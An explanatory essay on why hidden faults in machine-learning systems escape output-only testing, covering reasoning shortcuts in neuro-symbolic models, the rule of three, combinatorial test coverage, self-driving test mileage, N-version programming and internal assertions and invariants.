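Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, counted the solutions to the same task for a network that must take each reported bit from a single true bit. Only 24 relabellings, including the intended one, fit every label. They are the six orders of the bits, each with either no bits or any two bits reversed. With one training example instead of all eight, 192 relabellings fit.

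These numbers measure how many wrong solutions training could reach, but not how likely it is to reach one. A network might find the intended solution first even if there are thousands of others, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

#### A case in which the labels are enough

Training on final outputs can sometimes be enough to teach a network the right concepts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues presents a theorem for systems that use a single network to read each picture separately. The theorem requires the rule to give a different label to each pair of identical concepts. Addition meets this requirement because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums. If these pairs occur in the training data, only one reading of each digit fits the labels. A rule that labels two bits "same" or "different" does not meet the requirement, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 are both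 labelled "same". The network can then read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 without getting a label wrong.

Even when the theorem applies, a system with almost perfect labels may have somewhat worse concepts. With two pictures, the theorem limits the concept error only to a constant times the square root of the label error. Ignoring the constant, a system that gets 1 label in 10,000 wrong could misread 1 picture in 100.

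### How often do networks learn the wrong concepts?

Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on the three-bit task and on the sum of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data. They compared DeepProbLog with two systems that use the rules differently. The Semantic Loss adds a penalty during training when the network's concepts and label violate the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth. For each system, they trained networks until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly.

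All of these networks learned a shortcut on the three-bit task. On the digit sums, 97% of the networks learned one with DeepProbLog, 83% with the Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. None of the networks learned a shortcut when the researchers forced them to process each concept separately.

This is the clearest evidence that shortcuts arise in practice, because the networks had almost no label errors left that could explain their wrong concepts. It also shows that the problem is not limited to one way of building in the rules. All three systems reach the same conclusion from concepts that the network predicts with certainty, so a relabelling of the concepts that fits the labels in one system also fits them in the others.

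Separate processing was not enough when the researchers left out most of the combinations. In another experiment, they trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. This allows a network to exchange even and odd digits. For example, reading a 4 as a 3 and an 8 as a 9 still gives 12. The Semantic Loss network reached an *F1 score* of 0.993 for the sums but only 0.002 for the digits. (The F1 score combines the share of reported cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the system finds, and 1 is perfect.)

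#### Real driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues also used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images that show which of four actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) are possible. People have also annotated each image with 21 concepts, such as a red light, a clear road or an obstacle. The researchers trained DeepProbLog in three ways and averaged the scores over ten runs:

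| Training labels | F1 score for actions | F1 score for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| actions only | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| actions and concepts | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| concepts only | 0.648 | 0.603 |

The network that learned from actions alone was the best at choosing actions but the worst at recognising concepts. For some actions, it output the same combination of concepts for every image.

Shortcuts explain at most part of the gap between 0.394 and a perfect score. Networks that learned from concept labels reached only about 0.6, so some of the concepts must be hard to recognise or poorly annotated. For example, the annotations for left turns often mark a concept as absent when it is present. The difference of about 0.21 between the first two rows is a better estimate of what the network lost by learning from actions alone. That network also got many actions wrong, so some of its wrong concepts may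 be ordinary errors rather than shortcuts in the strict sense.

Adding concept labels lowered the score for actions by 0.032, so a team that looked only at the final score would keep the worse component, as with the disparity models of Wu and colleagues.

#### Five kinds of network compared

*rsbench*, a collection of tasks by Bortolotti and colleagues, can be used to compare systems with and without fixed rules. The researchers tested two systems with fixed rules, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, and three that learn the step from concepts to label themselves. These three are a concept-bottleneck model (which has named concepts), a plain neural network, and a network that first processes the images with CLIP, a large pre-trained image model.

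The table shows average F1 scores over ten runs on three of the tasks. In the first, the system adds two digits that are both even or both odd. In the second, it must recognise whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. The third uses computer-generated traffic scenes. The last column gives the action scores when the researchers introduced the ambulance rule without further training.

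| System | Digits: label | Digits: concepts | Shapes: label | Shapes: concepts | Driving: label | Driving: concepts | Driving: label with ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
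| Plain network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network with CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

A model's label score is a poor guide to whether its concepts are right. On the shapes, the network with CLIP got almost every label right with a concept score of only 0.32, while the concept bottleneck had the highest concept score but the lowest label score. Bortolotti and colleagues suspect that the bottleneck's final layer was too simple for the pattern. On the digits, DeepProbLog used only about half of the ten possible readings, so it must have given some different digits the same reading.

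The ambulance rule lowered the scores of all five systems. Wrong concepts plausibly caused the drop for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, because the researchers could replace the old rule with the new one while keeping the concepts. A plain network has no separate rule to replace, so its fall from 0.93 to 0.47 may only show that it had learned the old rule. The comparison also lacks a system with nearly perfect concepts. Testing one would show how much of the loss has other causes.

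Bortolotti and colleagues chose tasks that they could prove have shortcuts, so their results do not show how common shortcuts are elsewhere. In a 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list many neuro-symbolic systems that have learned shortcuts under standard conditions, but they consider it hard to estimate how often this happens in real-world applications.

### What changes when the rules are learned too?

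Like a neuro-symbolic predictor, a *concept-bottleneck model* outputs named concepts, but it turns them into a label with a learned layer instead of fixed rules. This creates more ways for wrong concepts to produce correct labels. For example, the unit called "pedestrian" could be active whenever there is *no* pedestrian, as long as the learned layer counts its activity toward the label "go".

The condition for an undetectable relabelling becomes weaker. It is no longer necessary that the intended rule gives the right label for the relabelled concepts, only that the final layer can learn *some* rule that does. In the driving example with two concepts, a sufficiently flexible layer can do this whenever the relabelling keeps the "go" combination apart from the three "stop" combinations. The network can report "go" scenes as any of the four combinations and each kind of "stop" scene as any of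 the remaining three, so the number of relabellings that fit is

$$4 \times 3^3 = 108$$

With the fixed rule, it was 27. A simpler final layer would rule out some of the 108.

Developers therefore train concept bottlenecks with labels for at least some concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues note that without any such labels, the model would be equivalent to a plain network. They labelled 100 examples for the digits, covering only 3, 4, 8 and 9, and about 700 examples for the driving scenes, covering nine concepts. The resulting concept scores were the highest of the five systems on every task, but never exceeded 0.61.

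A *neural module network* answers a question by chaining together small networks, one for each subproblem. To count the red cups in a picture, it might use one module to find cups, a second to keep the red objects and a third to count them. If developers train the chain on answers alone, and every training question about cups concerns red ones, the first module can learn to find only red cups while the second passes on whatever it receives. The count is right although neither of the first two modules does its intended job. When someone later asks for all the cups, the first module will leave out the blue ones.

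Modules usually pass each other numbers or maps of the image instead of named concepts, which gives them more ways to be wrong while the final output is right. For example, the first module might mark everything except the cups, and the second could learn to reverse the marks. *rsbench* did not include module networks, so this is a theoretical argument rather than a measured result.

#### Networks without named concepts

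Less of the theory applies to a network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. The basic argument still holds, because a loss on final outputs cannot distinguish between internal solutions with the same outputs. But the definition of a shortcut and the count do not carry over, as Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge, because both require someone to have specified the concepts and the rule that connects them to the label.

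Suppose a unit inside such a network responds to both pedestrians and red lights. If an engineer has named it the pedestrian detector, its responses to red lights are errors, but an unnamed unit with the same responses may be a good detector of reasons to stop.

Researchers can still choose a concept and check how well the network represents it. For the plain network and the one with CLIP, Bortolotti and colleagues used TCAV, which looks for a direction in the network's internal activity that separates examples with a concept from those without it. They warn that TCAV can add its own noise, so a low score may mean that the network does not distinguish the concept or that the method failed to find it. The network with CLIP had the lowest concept score in the driving task but lost the least under the ambulance rule, which suggests that the score missed something the network could use.

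### When is a correct label enough?

Reasoning shortcuts do not make the labels less accurate. They also do not make the system break its rules, because DeepProbLog and similar systems allow only labels that are consistent with the reported concepts. Marconato and colleagues accept both points in their overview and conclude that shortcuts are not a problem for anyone who needs only accurate labels that follow the rules.

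How far this reply holds depends on the kind of shortcut. A car that swaps pedestrians and red lights will choose the right action for any mix of the two, as long as the stop rule stays the same. The network that learned from two sums will get those two right but may fail on any other pair of the same digits, so even its label accuracy depends on future inputs resembling the training data.

The second half of the reply is weaker than it sounds, because the system compares its label with the concepts it has *reported*, not with what is on the road. If the ambulance reports a pedestrian as a red light and drives towards them, it still complies with all its rules.

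Accurate labels are therefore enough for a system with a fixed task and fixed rules, if people use only its final answers and have tested it on the inputs it will meet. A machine that adds the two digits on a form and passes on nothing but the sum could be such a case. They are not enough if anyone uses the concepts for something else:

- **Other rules.** The ambulance is one example. A team may also want to extend the car's network to recognise stop signs. Because a stop sign leads to the same action as a red light, the network may learn to treat the two as the same.
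- **Explanations.** After stopping for a pedestrian, the car with swapped concepts will give a red light as its reason.
- **Formal verification.** Engineers can use software to prove that a network has a certain property, for example that the car always stops when there is a pedestrian. The proof relies on the network's own concept of a pedestrian. If that concept responds to red lights, the engineers have proved that the car stops at red lights.

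## How does the rarity of revealing data grow with task complexity?

The self-driving car with the faulty pedestrian detector fails in only 2 of every million scenes, so testing it on a thousand random scenes will almost certainly miss the fault. The number of tests needed depends on how rare such revealing cases are, and they can be much rarer in complex tasks.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fault changes the final output on a share p of all inputs, and the tester draws each input independently of the others. The chance that a single test does not reveal the fault is 1 − p, and the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, therefore write the probability of at least one failure as

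$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Setting P to 95% and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*.

For the car, p is 0.000002, so the tester needs about 1.5 million random scenes. Choosing the scenes, or checking the detector's own result, reduces this number considerably:

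| Scenes in the test | Output-only test | Oracle at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| random | 1,500,000 | 150,000 |
| with a pedestrian in the car's path | 1,500 | 150 |
| with a pedestrian and no other cue to stop | 150 | 150 |

In the last row, the detector still misses 1 pedestrian in 50, but nothing masks the misses, so both kinds of test need 3/0.02 = 150 scenes.

The rule also works in reverse. If the car completes 1.5 million random scenes without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 2 in a million. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes many more scenes, because the tester needs to see roughly 100 failures. At a rate of 2 in a million, that would take 50 million scenes.

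All these numbers assume independent tests. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second produces 1.5 million in 42 hours, but a pedestrian in view for five seconds appears in 50 nearly identical pictures. If the detector misses her in one, it will probably miss her in the next, so the 50 pictures provide little more evidence than a single test.

### How extra conditions multiply the number of tests

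One unusual condition may be enough to reveal a fault in a simple task, but several may have to coincide in a more complex one. Suppose an airline's agent calculates refunds with today's exchange rate instead of the rate on the day of purchase. The customer gets the wrong amount only if they paid in a foreign currency, the rate has changed noticeably since then, and the fare rules don't limit the refund to a fixed sum. If each condition holds for 1 refund in 10, independently of the others, the fault affects 1 refund in 1,000.

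In general, if a revealing case needs k independent conditions that each have probability q, its probability is qᵏ, and the tester needs about 3/qᵏ random tests. With q = 0.1, this gives:

| Conditions (k) | Share of inputs that reveal the fault | Random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
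| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Each additional condition multiplies the number of tests needed by 1/q, where q is the probability that the condition holds, so the number grows much more slowly when conditions are common. If six conditions each hold half of the time, they coincide in 1 of 64 inputs, and about 190 tests are enough.

Longer chains of components have a similar effect. If a wrong result must pass through five later steps, and each lets it through half the time, it reaches the output in only 3% of cases.

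A complex system also has more places where faults can arise, which makes it easier to find one fault but not to find them all. Suppose a system has 100 faults that each change the output on a different 1 in a million inputs. The system fails on 1 input in 10,000, so 30,000 random tests have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one fault. Finding all 100 with the same probability takes about 7.6 million tests.

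Real programs show this pattern too. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which researchers repeatedly tested and repaired six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage and on 0.08% at the sixth. According to the fitted trend, each repair divided the failure rate by about four, so each new bug took about four times as many tests to find as the one before. For the other programs, the factor ranged from 1.7 to 37.

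#### When the conditions are correlated

The formula qᵏ does not apply to conditions that depend on one another. The probability of k conditions A₁ to Aₖ is then

$$P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_k \mid A_1,\dots,A_{k-1})$$

Suppose a car fails to brake only if its detector misses a pedestrian in ten pictures in a row, and the detector misses 2% of pedestrians in single pictures. If the misses were independent, ten in a row would happen about once in 10¹⁷ sequences. But if the detector has a 90% chance of missing her again after each miss, the probability is

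$$0.02 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.8\%$$

Such a correlation makes the failure more frequent, and therefore more dangerous but easier to find. (Conditions can also exclude each other, in which case the failure never happens.)

However, the tests must include the circumstances that bring the conditions together. Suppose all of a car's failures happen in thick fog, which occurs on 1 day in 50. A team that tests on ten randomly chosen days has an 82% chance of seeing no thick fog, however many scenes it records each day. By the rule of three, it needs about 150 days for a 95% chance of seeing any.

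### Most known failures need few conditions

Bug reports suggest that testing a complex program is not as hopeless as the table above might imply. A program with 50 settings could have a fault that appears only for one combination of all 50, but such faults are rare, at least among the ones that people find. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compiles data on how many input values or settings have to coincide to trigger a failure. For example, if a router fails only with one protocol and above a certain rate of traffic, the failure has two factors. The table below shows cumulative percentages.

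| Factors needed, at most | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | | 99 | 96 | | 100 |
| 6 | | 100 | 100 | | |

No failure in these collections needed more than six factors. This may be because programs contain few complicated decisions. In the software of two aircraft models, 74% of the 7,685 conditions that control a branch or loop depend on a single variable, and 98% depend on at most three. But this can't be the whole explanation, because failures usually involve more factors than these conditions do.

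These data could undercount complex failures. If a failure needs ten unusual conditions, users may never encounter it, and those who do may be unable to describe what triggered it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, report that only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. However, they found no sign that products already in use have more complex failures than software in development, although one would expect testing to remove the simple ones first. The medical devices, for example, were in use, and their failures were among the simplest.

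A failure that depends on only one factor can still be very rare. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its horizontal velocity was higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4, which caused a numerical conversion in the software to fail. Years of Ariane 4 flights could never have produced this condition.

#### Why a few tests can cover many combinations

If every failure depends on at most t factors, a tester only needs to include every combination of values for every group of t factors in the tests at least once, rather than every combination of all the factors. Testers call this *t-way coverage*.

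A system with 34 on/off settings has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, complete combinations, but Kuhn and colleagues report that 33 tests cover all combinations of any three settings. So few tests are enough because each one sets all 34 settings at once, and so covers one combination for each of the 5,984 possible groups of three. Each group has eight combinations, so at least eight tests are needed.

For n factors with v values each, the number of tests grows in proportion to

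$$v^t \log n$$

The logarithm arises because each random test has a 1 in 8 chance of containing any particular combination of three on-or-off settings, so on average it covers an eighth of the combinations that earlier tests missed. Doubling the number of settings from 34 to 68 creates about eight times as many three-setting combinations, but only 16 more random tests cut the number still missed by the same factor. The number of combinations of all the settings, however, rises from 17 billion to about 3 × 10²⁰.

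Increasing t requires more tests. For the same 34 settings, six-way coverage takes 522 tests, according to AFCEA, an association for military electronics and communications. Having more values per factor also adds many tests. For 20 inputs with ten values each, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover all four-way combinations, while testing every complete combination would take 10²⁰.

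This considerably reduces the test counts in the earlier table. A revealing case that needs three conditions, each with probability 0.1, takes about 3,000 random tests to find. If the tester can switch these and 31 other conditions on and off at will, 33 chosen tests are certain to include it. If the case needs six of the conditions, 522 chosen tests are enough, compared with 3 million random ones.

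However, the method depends on knowing the factors in advance and dividing continuous quantities such as speed into a few classes. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also warn that it may not suit software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes studies in which four-way to six-way coverage found every fault that exhaustive testing had found, but adds that this result is not guaranteed.

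Learned components are also hard to test because their failures can depend on factors the tester has not listed, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat. The detector in the example misses only 1 pedestrian in 50, so a single test scene with a pedestrian and no other cue to stop would probably not reveal the fault. The tester would need about 150 different versions of the scene to be reasonably sure of seeing a miss.

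Masking also increases t, the number of factors that must combine to reveal a fault. Suppose a car's detector fails when there is a pedestrian and fog, but the car stops anyway if there is a red light or a vehicle ahead. If we check the detector's own output, two-way coverage is enough to find the fault. If we check only whether the car stops, we need four-way coverage, because the fault shows only when there is also no red light and no vehicle ahead.

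### How many hours or miles would prove a low failure rate?

Covering combinations is a good way to find faults, but it does not show how often the system will fail in use. Estimating that rate requires testing under realistic conditions. By the rule of three, n independent tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

Butler and Finelli consider a system, such as flight-control software, that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. This corresponds to an average of one failure in 10 billion hours:

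| Copies tested at the same time | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, a team would need about three times as long without a single failure.

Butler and Finelli also examine whether engineers could predict the final failure rate from the bugs they have already repaired. For one program, the failure rate fell by a factor of four with each repair. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, and nobody can know whether the trend would hold for that long.

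The limit is less severe for systems that receive few inputs and can process them quickly. If a system handles one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. This does not help much with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. A tester also has to check that each answer is correct, which may take longer than producing the answer.

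#### Test miles for self-driving cars

The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, write that evaluating their safety in ordinary traffic would take hundreds of millions of miles. In a 2022 version of the paper, Liu and Feng put the human rate at about one fatality per 100 million miles and the safety driver's or software's *disengagements*, in which the car stops driving itself, at about 2 per 100,000 miles in California. The rule of three gives:

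| Event | Rate per mile | Miles for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement (California, 2021) | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 150,000 |
| Serious-injury collision from the Cruise fault, by Cruise's estimate | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million to 300 million |
| Fatality at the human rate | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| Fatality at a hundredth of the human rate | 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion |

A large fleet's record is stronger evidence about common events than about rare ones. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a fatality. By the rule of three, this only excludes rates above 3 per 100 million miles, so the fleet's fatality rate could still be almost three times that of human drivers. But if human drivers on the same roads have one injury crash per million miles, they would have about 100 over that distance. If the fleet has only 50, the difference is far too large to be chance.

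A good record for common crashes is weak evidence about a particular rare fault, since the two may have different causes. The record also covers only the software that drove those miles. If the company updates the planner halfway through, it needs a reason to count the earlier miles, such as evidence that the update cannot have made the car worse. Similarly, a record from dry city streets does not show how the same cars would do in snow.

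### Can testing the parts replace testing the whole?

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, argue that engineers can avoid these enormous numbers by testing components separately. They first show that an output-only test needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to 1/ε to tell whether a system's failure rate is at most ε or at least 2ε. At a rate of 2ε, the first failure takes 1/(2ε) examples on average, so a tester with far fewer examples will probably see no failures in either case.

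Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say an end-to-end system cannot avoid needing this much data, and they expect training to take several orders of magnitude more data than testing. But their argument about testing applies equally to a modular pipeline if testers check only its final output.

Checking intermediate results makes a different calculation possible. Consider a system that should prevent collisions with other vehicles. It fails if a vehicle is in a dangerous position (event z₂) and the detector misses it (event z₁), so the probability of failure is

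$$P(g) = P(z_2)\,P(z_1 \mid z_2)$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than any other vehicle. They consider this reasonable because vehicles in dangerous positions are close and easier to detect, and because unusual vehicles, which detectors often miss, are more likely to be at the side of the road than directly ahead. The tester can then measure the miss rate, P(z₁), on all vehicles and multiply it by P(z₂), the probability that a scene contains a dangerous vehicle, to get an upper bound on the system's failure rate. If 1 scene in 1,000 contains a dangerous vehicle and the detector misses 1 vehicle in 1,000, the system fails in at most one scene in a million. A few thousand labelled vehicles are enough to check the detector.

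Their general version allows some dependence between events. If T events must all happen for the system to fail, and earlier events raise the probability of each event by at most a factor c, then

$$P(g) \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

For three events with a probability of one in a million each and c = 1.1, the bound is

$$1.1^3 \times (10^{-6})^3 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-18}$$

The remaining question is how many examples it takes to show that each event is that rare. According to their lemma, if an event never occurs in m examples, its probability is at most

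$$\frac{4\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

where δ is the risk of being wrong. To be 95% confident about all three events together, the tester divides the 5% risk among them, which gives

$$m = \frac{4\ln(3/0.05)}{10^{-6}} \approx 16.4 \text{ million}$$

Each component has to process 16.4 million examples without a failure, but the same examples can be used to test all three. An output-only test would need more than 2 × 10¹⁸ examples to support the same bound, over 100 billion times as many. The lemma is more cautious than necessary, and the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives 4.1 million instead of 16.4 million.

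#### Failures that add up

The bound multiplies probabilities only because all of the events must happen together. This is the case for a car with a camera and a radar that can each detect a vehicle alone, since the car misses the vehicle only if both fail. In a pipeline where any one faulty component can cause a failure, the probabilities add instead. The tiny probabilities therefore come from redundancy, and dividing a system into modules is not enough to produce them.

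For the whole system, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also use a sum. If gⱼ is the failure of the j-th of k subsystems, and there is at least an even chance that none of them fails, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le 2\sum_{j=1}^{k} P(g_j) + P(\text{failure} \mid \text{no subsystem fails})$$

The last term covers failures that happen even though every subsystem works, such as a sudden tyre explosion. This term is assumed to be close enough to zero.

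This is a strong assumption, because an incomplete specification has the same effect as a burst tyre. Uber's software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. A path-prediction component that followed this rule would have passed any test of whether it did what its designers intended. A tester would again need about 3 billion scenes to show from the car's behaviour that such failures happen in fewer than 1 in a billion scenes.

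#### Failures that happen together

The value of c matters even more. With three events at one in a million each, the bound changes as follows:

| c | Bound on the probability that all three happen |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ |

At c = 10,000, the bound is no better than the failure rate of a single component.

Such values may sound extreme, but a shared cause can easily produce them. Imagine that a camera, a radar and a laser sensor each miss 10% of vehicles in heavy sleet and none in other weather, and that 1 scene in 100,000 has heavy sleet. Each sensor then misses one vehicle in a million overall. If their misses in sleet are independent, all three miss the same vehicle with a probability of

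$$10^{-5} \times 0.1^3 = 10^{-8}$$

This is 10 billion times the 10⁻¹⁸ we would get if the sensors' misses were independent in all weather. Once one sensor has missed a vehicle, the chance that another also misses it is one in ten instead of one in a million, so c is 100,000.

The Cruise crash also contradicts the assumption that dangerous objects are easier to detect, because the laser sensors detected only the raised leg of the woman lying directly in front of the car.

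Measuring c directly would use up most of the savings. To show that the camera's miss rate is at most 1.1 in a million when the radar has missed a vehicle, the tester would need about 2.7 million vehicles that the radar missed. If the radar misses one in a million, finding them would take about 2.7 trillion examples, and the third sensor would require far more. Butler and Finelli likewise argue that experiments cannot establish that redundant programs fail independently at very low failure rates.

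The bound is still useful if engineers have a good reason to believe c is small, for example because two sensors rely on different physical effects. It then shows how much less data they need. But confidence in the final number depends on that reason as much as on the 16.4 million examples.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Engineers have tried to make programs fail independently by having different teams write them from the same specification. In this method, called *N-version programming*, the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. As with the three voting computers, this greatly reduces the number of wrong answers only if the programs do fail independently.

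Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. The students could not discuss the task with each other, and every program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

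Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was correct on more than 99% of the inputs. But as many as eight failed on the same input. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, eight would have failed together in fewer than 1 in 5,000 experiments of this size. Ganssle, the editor of *The Embedded Muse*, quotes the experiment's conclusion that the results reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

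The failure count includes masked faults. Each program produced 241 results per input, and the researchers recorded a failure if any of them was wrong, even though only the launch decision was a true output. The experiment therefore shows that separately written components can produce wrong intermediate results on the same inputs, but not how often a majority would have made the wrong launch decision.

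Before the experiment, Knight and Leveson suspected that people make similar mistakes because some parts of a problem, such as the treatment of boundary cases, are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. The experiment covers only one problem, and most of the students had little professional experience, so the size of the effect could differ for other problems or more experienced programmers.

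*Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 post on the blog The Shape of Code, reports that interest in the method has revived because language models have made it cheap to write many versions. If the same model writes all of them, they may be less independent than the students' programs. Bai and colleagues tested coding agents that all used one language model, and the agents sometimes left the same kind of weakness in their code.

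### Why rare cases are also hard to learn from

The rarity of revealing data makes faults harder to prevent as well as to find. Each small training step averages the adjustments that would reduce a network's loss on a batch of examples. If one scene in a million is relevant to a certain danger, a batch of 1,000 random scenes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. Random variation among the other scenes also affects the average and can hide the little information that the rare scene provides.

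Liu and Feng call this the *curse of rarity*. They assume that only a share ρ of the examples is critical to safety, and that the adjustments from all other examples cancel out on average. They then compare the variance of the usual average with the variance that remains if the contribution of every ordinary example is set to zero:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$$

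When critical events make up one in a million examples, the variance is at least a million times as large. A team that kept sampling at random would need about a million times as many examples per step to compensate.

The variance is proportional to 1/ρ. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they define rarity as the number of zeros in 1/ρ. In the earlier table, each additional condition of probability 0.1 adds one zero and multiplies the variance by ten.

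The result also depends on ordinary and critical examples requiring adjustments of similar size. Liu and Feng consider this realistic mainly at the beginning of training, when the network's values are still random. Later, a network that already handles ordinary scenes well should need only small adjustments for them, which would reduce the noise. They say the exact condition is not necessary in practice, but the factor of 1/ρ may then be too high.

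According to Liu and Feng, methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often involves ratios above a million to 1. Sequences of errors are even rarer than single errors. Misclassifying one image may not matter, but several misclassifications in a row can be dangerous, as when Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman in Tempe.

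Masking makes the shortage worse for a system that learns only from final actions. In the running example, the detector misses 20 pedestrians in a million scenes, but 18 of those misses do not affect the car's action, so they provide little or no signal for correcting the detector. Labeling the pedestrians themselves would make all 20 useful for training.

Collecting more random driving data is therefore inefficient. Xu and colleagues write that large amounts of low-value data bring rapidly diminishing returns. They also distinguish rare scenes from valuable ones. A hot-air balloon above the road may be rarer than a pedestrian in fog, but if the car only has to drive on as usual, its response doesn't show whether it can detect people.

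## How must tests be designed to expose a hidden fault?

A random scene has a 2 in a million chance of exposing the faulty pedestrian detector through the car's behaviour. A tester is more likely to find the fault by checking the detector's own result or by choosing scenes in which the car's action depends on that result. They can also replace the result with a correct or a deliberately wrong one, or make dangerous scenes more frequent. Each method needs something that testing the car's behaviour alone does not, such as a definition of the correct detector result or a realistic simulator.

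### Checking results inside the system

An *assertion* is a statement that must be true at a certain point in a program, such as "this price is not negative". If the statement is false, the program reports an error even when the final output would have been correct. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) extends the idea to learned components. A model assertion is any function that takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is. In one example, one model finds objects with a laser sensor and another finds them with a camera. The assertion counts the laser model's objects that do not overlap with any of the camera model's.

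This check doesn't require labeled scenes. Suppose the detector in the running example uses a camera, and the car also has a laser-based detector that misses 5% of pedestrians, independently of the camera. The camera misses 20 pedestrians in a million scenes, and the assertion would report about 19 of them, whether or not the car stopped. It would not report pedestrians that both detectors miss, and in heavy sleet those could be most of the pedestrians the camera misses. It also checks only the objects that the laser-based detector finds, so it would not report a pedestrian that only the camera found.

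Engineers can also log each component's inputs and outputs and examine them later. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, recommend this because a team can then ask questions it did not anticipate when it built the system. Assertions catch gross errors, they write, but a pipeline can get worse while every assertion still holds. Many teams therefore compare the distribution of each input with the training data, which produces too many false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 inputs whose distributions have not changed would set off about 50 alarms per check.

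#### Invariants for results that nobody knows

An *invariant* is a relation that must hold between correct results, and a tester can check it without knowing the correct results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) uses invariants to catch faulty replies from APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from one another. For example, an agent might request the number of human liver samples in a catalogue but misname the filter for liver. Some APIs ignore a filter they do not recognise, so they return the number of all human samples and report success. Of 15 public research APIs, 11 silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake, and the counts were up to 691 times too large.

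Such a count looks normal by itself. But the human samples from the liver and those from elsewhere must add up to all human samples:

$$N(\text{human and liver}) + N(\text{human and not liver}) = N(\text{human})$$

Suppose there are 120 human samples and 30 come from the liver. A correct API returns 30 for liver samples, 90 for non-liver samples and 120 for all samples. An API that ignores the liver filter returns 120 for all three queries, so the liver and non-liver counts add up to 240 instead of 120.

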